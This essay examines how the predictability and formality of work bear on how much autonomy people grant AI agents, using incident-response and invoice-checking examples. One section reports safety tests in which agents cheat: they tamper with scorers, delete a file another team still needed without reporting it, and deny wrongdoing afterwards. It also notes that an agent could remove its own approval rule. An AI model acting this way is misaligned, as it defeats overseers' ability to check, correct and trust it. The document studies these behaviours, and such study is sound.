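# Predictability of work and how much autonomy people grant AI agents

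## What it means to give an AI agent autonomy, and what makes work predictable

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal, rather than only answering questions. Anyone who works with one has to decide how much it may do on its own. One influential view is that this depends on how formal the work's procedures are and how well people can foresee what comes next.

A company's security team prepares for attacks, detects incidents, contains them by cutting off the affected machines, restores service, and then reviews what happened. Suppose the team adds an AI agent that watches network traffic, picks out indicators of compromise (traces of a break-in, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file), and can load them into the system that blocks traffic. The US Army researcher Hauptman (2025) reports in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*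 that incident responders have suggested roughly this job for AI.

The team's path from preparation to review is its workflow, the sequence of steps, decisions and handovers by which a piece of work gets done. At some point along it, the team has to decide what the agent may do. Whether the agent may block an address at three in the morning without waking anyone is a question of permission. Whether it may go through an employee's laptop when the analyst expected it to read the firewall logs is a question of method, which the team has to settle separately.

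### Agents, tools and teammates

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent). Because autonomy is one of five dimensions, a system can score high on the others and still wait for permission at every step. The vagueness of the term causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which users hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far the agent would go in response.

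An AI teammate is an agent that holds a role in a team and whose work others depend on. An agent that watches a network overnight is a teammate if the morning shift plans its day around the agent's list of compromised machines, whereas a scanner that an analyst runs by hand is a tool. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, define a human-AI team fairly loosely, as people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to finish a task. Hauptman also requires the AI to fill an interdependent role of its own and to be able to carry out a task in full once a person has approved it, which excludes systems that can only advise.

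### Formal structure and predictability

Formal structure is the degree to which a workflow's steps, roles and rules are written down and binding. Predictability is how well people can use past cases to foresee the next case and the right response to it. The two often occur together, since rules are easiest to write for work that repeats. But they are separate properties, and all four combinations of high and low structure and predictability exist.

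Payroll is formal and predictable. Contracts and tax tables fix the calculation, and next month's run will look much like this month's. A court trial is formal but hard to predict. Rules of procedure determine who speaks when and what evidence the jury may hear, but no lawyer can predict the verdict from earlier trials or be sure what a witness will say under cross-examination. Opening up a small café each morning is predictable but has hardly any formal structure. There is no manual, but the same deliveries and regulars turn up, and whoever has the keys knows what to do. A researcher chasing an odd result in the laboratory has no binding procedure to follow and gets little guidance from past puzzles.

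Incident response is closer in predictability to the trial than to payroll. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Despite this formal structure, Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations do not control their attackers' tactics and cannot know when the next incident will come, only that one will. When NIST issued the previous edition in 2012, most incidents were narrow and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The current edition no longer describes how to carry out each activity, because the details change too often, and vary too much between organisations,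 for one static document to hold them.

So having many rules is weak evidence that work is predictable. In some fields, people may even write rules because the work is unpredictable. For example, a security team decides in advance who calls the lawyers and who may shut down a server because it cannot predict what an attacker will do.

The steps in incident response also vary widely in how predictable they are. Predictability has two parts, the next case and the right response, and one can be predictable when the other is not. The team does not know when an employee will report a suspicious email, but it knows what to do when one does. A break-in through a previously unknown flaw is unpredictable in both respects. Restoring a server from a backup that the team tested last month may be nearly routine, even during an attack that is not. It therefore makes more sense to judge the predictability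 of each step than that of the whole workflow. Predictability also depends on who is judging it, since a new team without records has few past cases to go on, while a veteran may find the same alert familiar.

The predictability of the work is different from the predictability of the agent, which may handle a routine case in an odd way. Predictable work can also do great damage when it goes wrong. A faulty payroll run, for example, can leave a thousand people unpaid. How much an error matters depends partly on reversibility, which is how fully and easily people can undo an action. An analyst can reconnect a laptop in a minute but can't recover a wiped disk that has no backup.

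### Freedom from approval and discretion over method

The word "autonomy" also has two meanings. Freedom from approval is how far an agent may act without a person's sign-off, and discretion over method is how far it chooses its own steps and tools.

A security team might give its agent one rule: disconnect any machine that contacts an address on the blocklist, and leave a note for the morning shift. The agent does this all night with nobody watching. It has almost complete freedom from approval but almost no discretion, because the team has already made every choice. An analyst might instead ask the agent to find out how an attacker got in. The agent decides which logs to read and which explanations to test, and it writes its own scripts, but it cannot change any network settings without the analyst's approval. In this case it has wide discretion but little freedom from approval.

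Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw a closely related contrast in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define "agency" as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and "autonomy" as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Their example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but processes sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this sense is not quite the same as discretion over method, because it depends heavily on which tools the agent has, whereas discretion depends on who chooses among them. An agent with forty tools and a fixed order for using them can do many things but has little discretion.

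Discretion also comes in degrees, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses as "granularity of control", or how specific a person's instructions to the system must be. When control is tight, a person programs the task's specifications and parameters. Under playbook control, the person picks from a set of preset behaviours, or plays, each a template known to work for a particular goal. A play leaves some choices open, which the supervisor can make when handing over the task or leave to the system during the work. With goal-based control, the person supplies only the high-level aim. To contain an attack, the security team could write a script for each type of alert, choose from a menu of containment plays, or tell the system only to stop the attack spreading.

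On this axis, a constrained agent has steps, tools or instructions that are largely fixed in advance. An autonomous agent plans its own steps towards a goal, though it may still need approval for some actions. These labels can mislead newcomers, because the blocklist agent that runs unsupervised all night is constrained, while the investigator that waits for a signature is autonomous.

Even the companies that build agents emphasise different sides of the distinction. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises working without the user. They also quote Anthropic's definition, which refers to systems in which large language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". This describes discretion, which an agent could have while still asking permission for everything it does.

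### Who decides and who acts

Most attempts to measure autonomy rank it in levels. This practice dates to the 1970s, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles. A shorter scale, adapted from 1995 work by the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, has five. Endsley and Kiris were concerned about people who supervise automation, lose track of the situation and then have to take over when it fails. The five levels, applied to the infected laptop, are as follows.

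| Level | The person | The agent | In the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decides and acts | Has no part | An analyst spots the infected laptop and disconnects it |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | The agent recommends disconnecting the laptop; the analyst makes the choice and does it |
| Consensual | Approves or refuses | Selects the action, and carries it out once the person agrees | The agent prepares the disconnection and waits for a yes |
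| Monitored | Watches and can veto | Decides and acts unless the person steps in | The agent starts disconnecting the laptop; the analyst can stop it |
| Full automation | Has no part | Decides and acts | The agent disconnects the laptop, and no analyst has a say |

The step from consensual to monitored is probably the one that matters most in daily use, because it changes what the agent does when nobody responds. If the analyst is asleep, a consensual agent does nothing, while a monitored agent goes ahead. The National Academies call these levels "management by consent" and "management by exemption" in an account of uncrewed vehicles.

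Human-AI teaming researchers often use a coarser division. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) sorts agents into those with no autonomy, partial autonomy and high autonomy. It counts a system that needs human input for every decision or action as having no autonomy. Hauptman describes partial autonomy as starting where the AI can carry out a whole task after a person approves it, which is the consensual level in the table, so an agent at the decision support level would be a tool.

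The National Academies report that critics say such scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed split of the work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Endsley and David Kaber, another researcher in the field, reply that levels can change from moment to moment, and that without them nobody can say what "semi-autonomous" means. Their reply seems fair on those points, but a different limitation matters more for agents that plan. The five levels measure how free an agent is to make a given decision without approval, but not how much discretion it has over method. The blocklist agent is at full automation and the investigator is only at the consensual level, even though the investigator makes far more choices.

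### The role left to the user

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role. They vary only that role and keep the same agent, tools and request, which is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any point. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant who gives feedback and preferences. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take control directly. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed alone, such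 as when it lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer who has an activity log to read and an emergency off-switch.

The levels in Feng and colleagues' scale only partly match those in the Endsley and Kiris scale. An operator's agent resembles decision support, and an observer's agent resembles full automation. An approver has consensual control over some actions but not others, so one agent can be at two of the older levels at once. The collaborator and the consultant have no real counterpart, because the older scale covers whether a person accepts, refuses or overrides an action, but not who made the plan behind it. Feng and colleagues include planning, but they mix the two kinds of independence. As their levels rise, the user usually gives up both the right to approve and the right to choose the method.

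### Four kinds of authority

A framework from software engineering separates these ideas again. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metamodel, a general template for describing a team's people and agents, tasks, work products, rules and patterns of collaboration. It defines autonomy as authority over four things.

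Authority to execute a task, the most basic kind, lets the security agent disconnect a laptop when told to. Authority to decompose a task lets it break "contain this intrusion" into steps of its own, which is the core of discretion over method. Authority to initiate a task lets it open an investigation that nobody requested. Authority to reconfigure the collaboration lets it change who takes part, how work passes between them, or which constraints apply. An agent that may change the constraints could in principle remove the rule that makes it ask for approval.

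Hasan and colleagues build five levels out of these four authorities. A passive tool has none of them, and a suggestive assistant may offer material but executes nothing. A delegated executor carries out assigned tasks within set boundaries. A proactive actor may also decompose and initiate tasks, but humans must still approve critical decisions. An autonomous orchestrator holds all four authorities under human oversight. The levels make fewer distinctions than the authorities do, because decomposition and initiation are both introduced at the proactive level. The investigating agent, which plans freely but starts nothing on its own, therefore falls between two levels. For a team writing down what its agent may do, the four separate questions are more useful than the single level.

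### Autonomy as a choice

Granted autonomy is the independence people choose to allow an agent, and it need not match the agent's capability. Feng and colleagues point out that developers can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Organisations treat people the same way. A newly hired engineer may know how to shut down a server and still need two signatures to do it. Hauptman compares setting an agent's autonomy to fixing a worker's place in the management hierarchy.

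Hasan and colleagues write the idea as a formula:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

Capability is not an input to the formula, although their metamodel uses it elsewhere to determine which actors can perform a task. They illustrate the formula with a tool in which several AI agents help a person write software requirements. While the team is generating requirements, the developer and quality-assurance agents only make suggestions to a third agent, which writes the draft. When the team ranks the requirements, the same two agents produce ranked lists that feed directly into the result. With this change of role, their level rises from suggestive assistant to delegated executor, although their ability is the same. The formula states which factors should matter, but it cannot yet produce a number because the function f is undefined. Hasan and colleagues leave that to future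 work, and they have not tested the metamodel on working teams.

An agent's capability still sets a sensible upper limit on how much autonomy people should give it. Hauptman warns against letting an agent make decisions for which it lacks the programming, context or reasoning ability. People can also easily confuse capability with autonomy when measuring them. To assign an autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But this test measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability. A developer could deploy the same agent with an approval step before every action, so their definition of autonomy as a design decision is more useful than their test.

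People choose how much autonomy to grant an agent, so they can also revise it. The National Academies describe autonomy as a "dynamic functional state" that both human and AI team members can be in to varying degrees. Under adaptive autonomy, an agent's independence changes with the situation. The security team might require approval for every disconnection on an ordinary afternoon and drop the requirement while ransomware is spreading. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, where the human operator does. They cite the US Air Force's ground-collision system as one that takes control by itself when a fighter aircraft is about to crash into terrain. An operator who makes the change can prepare for it, but may be too busy to make it when it is most needed.

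Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have more independence or less when its work is predictable. For example, a security team receives suspicious emails every day, and the right response hardly varies: check the link, block the sender, and warn whoever clicked. Some researchers would let the agent handle such work alone, since the team already knows what a good response looks like. They can cite *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), by Hauptman and three co-authors, which reports a survey of 103 people about AI teammates in incident response. Others would write a fixed script for work this regular and let an agent plan its own steps only on open-ended problems. Still others would first ask what damage a mistake could do and who would be responsible for it.

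## The case for more independence where work is formal and predictable

*Adapt and Overcome* provides the most direct support for letting agents do routine work alone. Hauptman, Beau Schelble, Nathan McNeese and Kapil Chalil Madathil published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2023. They surveyed people about AI teammates and concluded that the formality and predictability of the work can determine how much autonomy an AI teammate gets. A survey can only show what people think, so the case also needs an argument that they are right.

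### The 2023 study

*Adapt and Overcome* reports a factorial survey of 103 people, who judged short invented situations called vignettes. In a factorial survey, researchers vary the details of the vignettes and compare answers to work out which details affected people's judgements, something people often can't report accurately themselves. All ten vignettes concerned an AI teammate's level of autonomy in incident response. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the respondents about how an agent that could adapt its autonomy would affect a team's performance and cohesion.

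The study used three levels of autonomy (none, partial and high), according to *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), a later experiment that adapted the scale.

Hauptman and three co-authors concluded that a team can use its work cycle to assign autonomy levels. A work cycle is a recurring series of phases, such as the path from preparation to review in incident response. The team chooses the agent's level for each phase based on how formal the processes are and how predictable the tasks are.

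This conclusion contains two separate claims. The first is that an agent needs more human oversight where processes are less defined. The second is that the more defined a team's processes are, the more accurately the team can choose the agent's levels of autonomy in advance and let them change automatically as the work moves on. For example, a security team could plan for the agent to quarantine suspicious emails alone but ask before it touches a server. The team could not plan as well for a type of attack it has never seen.

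Formal structure is a reason to expect that a team can decide an agent's autonomy in advance, but it doesn't by itself show that the autonomy should be high. For example, if the rules require two signatures before anyone shuts down a production server, the team can easily set the agent's level of autonomy for that step, and the right level is the lowest one.

The interviews concerned the change from one level to another, and the researchers concluded that an effective human-AI team needs dynamic, human-like ways of adapting. People constantly adapt this way at work, and an agent that does the same comes across more as a teammate than as a tool. A new analyst, for example, checks with a colleague before blocking an address, stops checking after a few weeks, and starts again when something looks odd.

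In 2025 Hauptman drew on the study to recommend AI teammates for roles that consist of strictly applying predefined actions. Drawing on later work by the same group, Hauptman said that people should keep roles that need nuanced judgement or frequent adaptation to new situations. Hauptman also warned that an agent can add to its colleagues' workload and stress if it needs too much oversight or acts unexpectedly. Requiring people to approve an agent's actions therefore adds to their work even when nothing goes wrong.

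*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy* cites the study as showing that people prefer higher autonomy when risk is low and more control when the stakes are high, and does not mention predictability. This reading and the one based on predictability could both be right, because the routine steps in incident response are often harmless. People who want agents to be independent in predictable phases may want this because those phases are safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need vignettes about predictable but dangerous work, such as the weekly deletion of old backups, and about unpredictable work in which mistakes do no harm.

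The idea has since reappeared in the same field. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes five autonomy levels for the centres where analysts monitor an organisation's networks. At one of the higher levels, analysts review the AI's work periodically and otherwise step in only when the AI flags uncertainty or a novel attack pattern. Involving analysts when an attack is novel is roughly what one would expect if the AI had been left to work alone because the work was predictable.

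### Why a track record might justify independence

The reasoning behind the view goes roughly like this:

1. In predictable work, future cases resemble past ones.
2. An agent's record on past cases is therefore good evidence of how it will do on the next.
3. Where written rules define the right response, people can see when the agent has departed from it, so a clean record really is clean.
4. Once an agent has a long clean record, a person who approves each action will rarely change the outcome, and the team loses little by dropping the approval.

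Predictability makes an agent's track record relevant to new cases, and formality makes that record trustworthy because people can check the results against a written standard. An agent that ordered milk and pastries for a small café would face similar mornings, but without a written standard the owner might not notice for weeks that it was ordering slightly too much. In a court, anyone can check whether a filing met the deadline, but a lawyer's past wins don't help much in predicting the next verdict.

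Some simple statistics show how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that an agent fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. As a check, an agent with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time.

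The upper bound on the error rate falls slowly, from about 10% after 30 clean runs to 0.1% after 3,000. A security team that receives 200 suspicious emails a day would collect 300 clean runs by the second afternoon, but would still have to allow for up to two mistakes a day.

The main difficulty is assuming that the next case will be like the last. Suppose that 5% of future emails are of a kind the agent has never handled, and that it might fail on every one of them. The ceiling on its failure rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Another 3,000 clean runs on familiar emails would lower this only to a little over 5%. A longer record of familiar emails can't bring the ceiling below the share of unfamiliar ones, because it contains no information about them. This is the mathematical version of the claim that autonomy should depend on predictability.

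A further problem in security work, mostly absent from payroll, is that attackers choose the next case and can pick one because it differs from the last. If an agent blocks every email with a suspicious link, a sensible attacker will send one without a link. An agent's record against last month's attackers may therefore be worth less than the formula suggests, even when the emails look much the same.

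The formula also counts only the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of an agent's failures, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs is 2%, and if they catch one in ten, it is 10%. The premise about written rules matters because exact rules make failures easier to catch. If a rule specifies exactly which machines to disconnect, an analyst can find nearly every departure by comparing the agent's log with the rule, which isn't possible with an instruction like "Use good judgement about suspicious machines".

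Suppose the record is sound and the failure rate is 1%. An analyst who takes two minutes over each approval will spend 200 minutes for every faulty action, and may still approve it after seeing 99 good ones. That is a poor use of time if the fault only disconnects a laptop, but it might be worthwhile if the fault would wipe a disk. So the premises support dropping approval only when a failure would do less harm than the time lost to checking. The argument from predictability leaves out this condition.

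### Older versions of the idea

Organisation theorists made a similar argument about human workers. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "performance programs", ready-made responses that organisations develop for familiar situations and that require little or no fresh thinking. Simon later distinguished programmed decisions, which are repetitive enough for an organisation to have worked out a definite procedure, from non-programmed decisions, which are new or badly structured. A clerk who follows a programme does not need to consult a manager, because the programme already contains the manager's decision.

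In a 1967 paper, the sociologist Charles Perrow divided routine from non-routine work more finely. He asked how many exceptional cases a worker meets and whether the worker has an analysable way to solve them. These questions correspond fairly well to the two parts of predictability, predicting the next case and predicting the right response. The table applies Perrow's four types of work to the security team.

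| Exceptions | Is there a known way to find the answer? | Perrow's type | In the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | Routine | Blocking the sender of a familiar type of phishing email |
| Many | Yes | Engineering | Cleaning infected machines, where each infection differs but the method of tracing it is standard |
| Few | No | Craft | Judging whether an employee's odd login is innocent, which experienced analysts do largely by feel |
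| Many | No | Non-routine | Working out how an unknown attacker got in |

The track-record argument is strongest for routine work. It may also hold for engineering work, since an agent can have a good record with a method even if no two cases are alike, although the team would need to check that the record covers enough variety. It is harder to apply to craft work. The cases repeat, so a record should carry over, but without an explicit standard the team may struggle to tell which of the agent's past judgements were correct.

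In a 1979 paper, the management scholar William Ouchi argued that when managers do not personally direct work, how their organisation can control it depends on what they know. If they understand how the work turns into results, they can control behaviour by checking that people follow the right steps. If they can measure the results, they can control output and leave the steps alone. If they can do neither, as in a research laboratory, they have to rely on shared values and careful selection of people, which Ouchi called clan control.

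Applied to AI agents, Ouchi's analysis shows that a team can stop approving actions without giving up control. It can check the agent's behaviour by comparing its log with the rules, or check its output by counting the infected machines it missed. Formal and predictable work tends to allow both checks. Where neither is possible, the team would have to trust the agent's values, and it has less reason to trust newly installed software in this way than a colleague of ten years' standing.

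These theories favour freedom from approval in predictable work, but if anything they oppose discretion over method. March and Simon's clerk acts without asking but has little say over how to act, and Perrow likewise expected people in routine work to have little discretion. The track-record argument also supports limiting discretion over method, because an agent that invents a new procedure for each case makes its next run less like its last, which weakens the evidence for giving it freedom. The blocklist agent is close to the ideal case because it follows a single rule.

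### Work as written and work as done

An organisation's written procedures can differ a great deal from what its staff do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied this in an accounting office in the early 1980s. The official procedure for paying a supplier was a fixed sequence of order, receipt, invoice and payment. In practice, documents went missing, and staff pieced together what had happened from partial records until the file looked as it should. They produced the orderly file at the end, so it did not show that they had followed the steps in order. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued more generally that people use plans as a resource for acting, but that plans do not determine what they do.

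If Suchman is right, a team that judges formality by its rulebook may be wrong about how predictable its work is. In the blocklist example, the analysts all know that the finance server contacts a supplier at the end of each month, and that the supplier's address was put on the list by mistake. They leave the server alone, but nobody has written this down. An agent that follows the rule perfectly will cut off the server on the day the company pays its staff.

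Workers are also sometimes bound by rules they can't see. World of Workflows, a benchmark set in business software, tests agents on tasks where one change can trigger hidden rules elsewhere in the system.

A defender of the track-record argument can reply that the record should come from the work as people actually do it. If the agent first runs alongside the analysts for two months, proposing actions without carrying them out, it will twice propose disconnecting the finance server. The analysts will refuse, and the team will discover its unwritten exception. The trial measures predictability directly, so the team no longer has to infer it from the existence of a manual.

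This reply seems good, but it weakens the original claim because it keeps predictability as a guide to autonomy by giving formal structure less weight. It also weakens the premise that written rules make errors visible. The agent that obeyed the blocklist rule was wrong and the analysts who broke it were right, yet an auditor who compared the log with the rulebook would have faulted the analysts. Formal rules help only to the extent that somebody keeps them up to date with the exceptions, and a team that hands a task to an agent may lose the people who knew those exceptions.

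### Predictable work and unpredictable agents

Agents can also be unpredictable when their work is predictable. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models, each showing the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

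*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

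Clearing a cache is about as routine as any office task. The models all faced the same scenarios, so the nearly eightyfold difference between the best and the worst must come from the agents. Even models from the same company differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that granted autonomy based only on the task would treat all of these models alike.

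Formal instructions don't reliably stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode reports running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit rules against cheating, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models.

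Agents may also fail to report what they have done. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating on security tasks and found that all of them attempted it, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When testers asked afterwards, most of the models did not acknowledge any wrongdoing. This matters for the 3/n bound because an unnoticed failure is recorded as a success. If a team relies on the agent's own account of its work, even a long clean record may be very weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

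A supporter of the track-record argument can reply that a team should judge an agent by how it has done on these tasks, not by the work alone. An agent that cheats in 63% of runs would fail that test within a few cases, provided somebody was checking. The rates also come from scenarios that Gray Swan assembled to measure cheating, so they probably overstate how often an agent would cheat at blocking phishing emails.

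That reply is right about the worst agents but less reassuring about the best. An agent that cheated at a steady 0.8% would get through a trial of 100 runs without cheating about 45% of the time, and through 300 runs about 9% of the time. So a team can easily run a sensible trial, see nothing wrong, and still have an agent that will cheat in about one of every 125 cases. The record also applies only to a particular model with particular instructions. When the supplier replaces the model, the team should arguably restart its count of clean runs, or at least give the old count little weight, even though the work hasn't changed.

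When work is predictable, a team can find out fairly quickly and with fairly little effort whether an agent is reliable. The team still has to check, so predictability is better understood as a condition that helps it evaluate an agent than as a reason to trust one.

### Opinions about imagined agents

The 103 respondents in *Adapt and Overcome* judged a hypothetical teammate. The study came out in 2023, so they can't have worked with the agents that companies now deploy, and what they say they would allow may differ from what they would do after a real agent took down the wrong server. Their preference for an arrangement also doesn't show that it works. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, finds that more autonomy is not uniformly beneficial or harmful. By its account, the outcome depends on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility passes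 between them, and whether the person can stay aware of what is going on.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. The review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world. Hauptman likewise acknowledges that most research on human-AI teams has used low-risk or gaming settings, and calls for pilot programmes in working organisations.

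Opinions are relevant evidence because people decide how much autonomy to grant, and a scheme that a team finds unreasonable will not last long, however well it performs. The vignettes also have one advantage over observing a workplace, since researchers can vary the situation while holding the agent fixed.

Newer evidence also comes from people who use real agents. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open AI model for mathematics and agentic search, whose developers used agents throughout their research and development. Nine core contributors then rated how much responsibility agents could take in 11 types of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 3, the AI manages routine workflows but needs human approval for consequential decisions. At level 4, it plans, carries out and revises the work independently, within goals and limits that people set. Operational tasks such as running experiments and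 deploying models reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never went above level 3.

This is broadly the pattern the 2023 respondents would have expected, if running experiments is more predictable than inventing an architecture. The developers also concluded that it is better to describe autonomy for each task than to give the whole workflow a single level. But nine people rating their own project is weak evidence, and the ratings partly reflect what agents can do, as well as what the developers would let them do. Operational tasks may also be easier to check, since people notice a failed deployment quickly but may take longer to notice a mediocre architecture.

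The ZGCM-1 developers' view also conflicts with the older theory of March and Simon, who would have expected this operational work to follow a fixed programme. An agent at level 4 plans its own steps, so the developers saw room for it to choose its methods as well as act without approval.

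## The case for fixed steps in predictable work and free choice in open-ended work

Many engineers who build AI systems for businesses would agree with March and Simon. If people know the steps of a job, these engineers write them into code and use an AI model only for the parts that code can't do. They let an agent plan only when nobody can know the steps beforehand. On this view, an agent should have less independence in predictable work, which sounds like the opposite of what Hauptman and three co-authors concluded in 2023.

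### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is an early statement of this view. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote it in December 2024, after the company had worked with dozens of teams building agents. It distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. "Workflow" usually has a broader meaning, so "fixed workflow" is a clearer name for the predefined kind.

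A fixed workflow can use a lot of AI, even though its developers decide in advance what can happen next. In prompt chaining, one model call writes an outline, code checks it, and a second call writes the document. In routing, a model sorts customers' messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions, and code sends each type to its own procedure.

Schluntz and Zhang recommend fixed workflows for well-defined tasks because such workflows are predictable and consistent. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict how many steps are needed, but warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

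Even a low error rate compounds over many decisions. Suppose a model gets each decision right 99% of the time and a single wrong decision spoils the job. An agent that makes 50 decisions in a row will succeed with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. If developers correctly settle 48 of those decisions in advance, the probability rises to 0.99^2, or about 98%. Real agents do better because they can notice a failed step and try again. The argument also only applies to work developers can predict, since they have to know the 48 answers in advance.

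The advice has changed little since then. Microsoft tells developers to ask "who should decide what happens next?" for each step, and to choose between the model, ordinary code and a person. If a document must go through drafting, review, revision and approval in that order, the developer should fix the order and let agents work within it. IBM is stricter about compliance checks, financial transactions and governance approvals, which it wants to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result.

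In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose that developers use code alone where every step has a well-defined answer, a fixed workflow with model calls where some steps require understanding language, and an agent only where the workflow has to be worked out during the task.

### Work openness

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do digital work, defines work openness as the extent to which an agent has to discover the relevant objects, rules and permissions during the work instead of receiving them with the request.

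In the most closed tasks, an agent answers a question about a passage it is given. In more open work, it must find out which files in a shared workspace matter, and sometimes what it is allowed to do. In one simulated bank, a customer asks an agent to unlock a card. The agent must find the policy and check the card's status to learn that a security hold prevents this and that it should offer to refer the case to the security team.

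Openness depends on what the agent receives at the start, and predictability depends on what people can learn from past cases. Suppose an agent collects sales figures every Monday from a shared drive where each branch names its files differently. The job is predictable to anyone who has done it before, but open to an agent that starts afresh each week. An exam question about a supplied text is not open, because the agent has all the material, but it can be unpredictable if earlier questions are little help in answering it.

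A team can often make work less open by recording what an agent would otherwise have to look for, such as where each branch keeps its figures, though this won't make an attacker more predictable. When work is predictable but open, recording this information is therefore the sensible first step, and the team may then not need an agent that plans.

### Checking an invoice both ways

Suppose a company orders 40 chairs for £4,800 and the supplier invoices it for £4,850. Before paying, the accounts team compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, a check accountants call a three-way match. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent for this job that also takes account of tolerances, limits and earlier invoices.

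The company could build a fixed workflow, or it could give a planning agent access to its email and accounts and tell the agent to pay the invoice if it is correct.

| Part of the job | Fixed workflow | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | A model fills in a set form | The agent reads it and decides what matters |
| Finding the order | Code looks up the order number | The agent searches, and may ask the buyer |
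| Comparing the figures | Code accepts a difference of up to 2% | The agent judges whether it can explain the difference |
| Handling a mismatch | Code sends the invoice to a clerk | The agent investigates, and may ask a clerk |
| Paying | Code schedules the payment | The agent schedules the payment |

The extra £50 is about 1% of the order, so the fixed workflow pays. The planning agent might pay too, or it might spend several minutes looking for a delivery charge. With either design, the company could choose whether to require a person to approve the payment.

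A fixed workflow is much cheaper to run than an agent. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent doing three kinds of everyday task, such as moving an alarm on a phone. A second agent turned the records of successful runs into fixed workflows. On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. A typical workflow run cost 1/98 as much as an agent run and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

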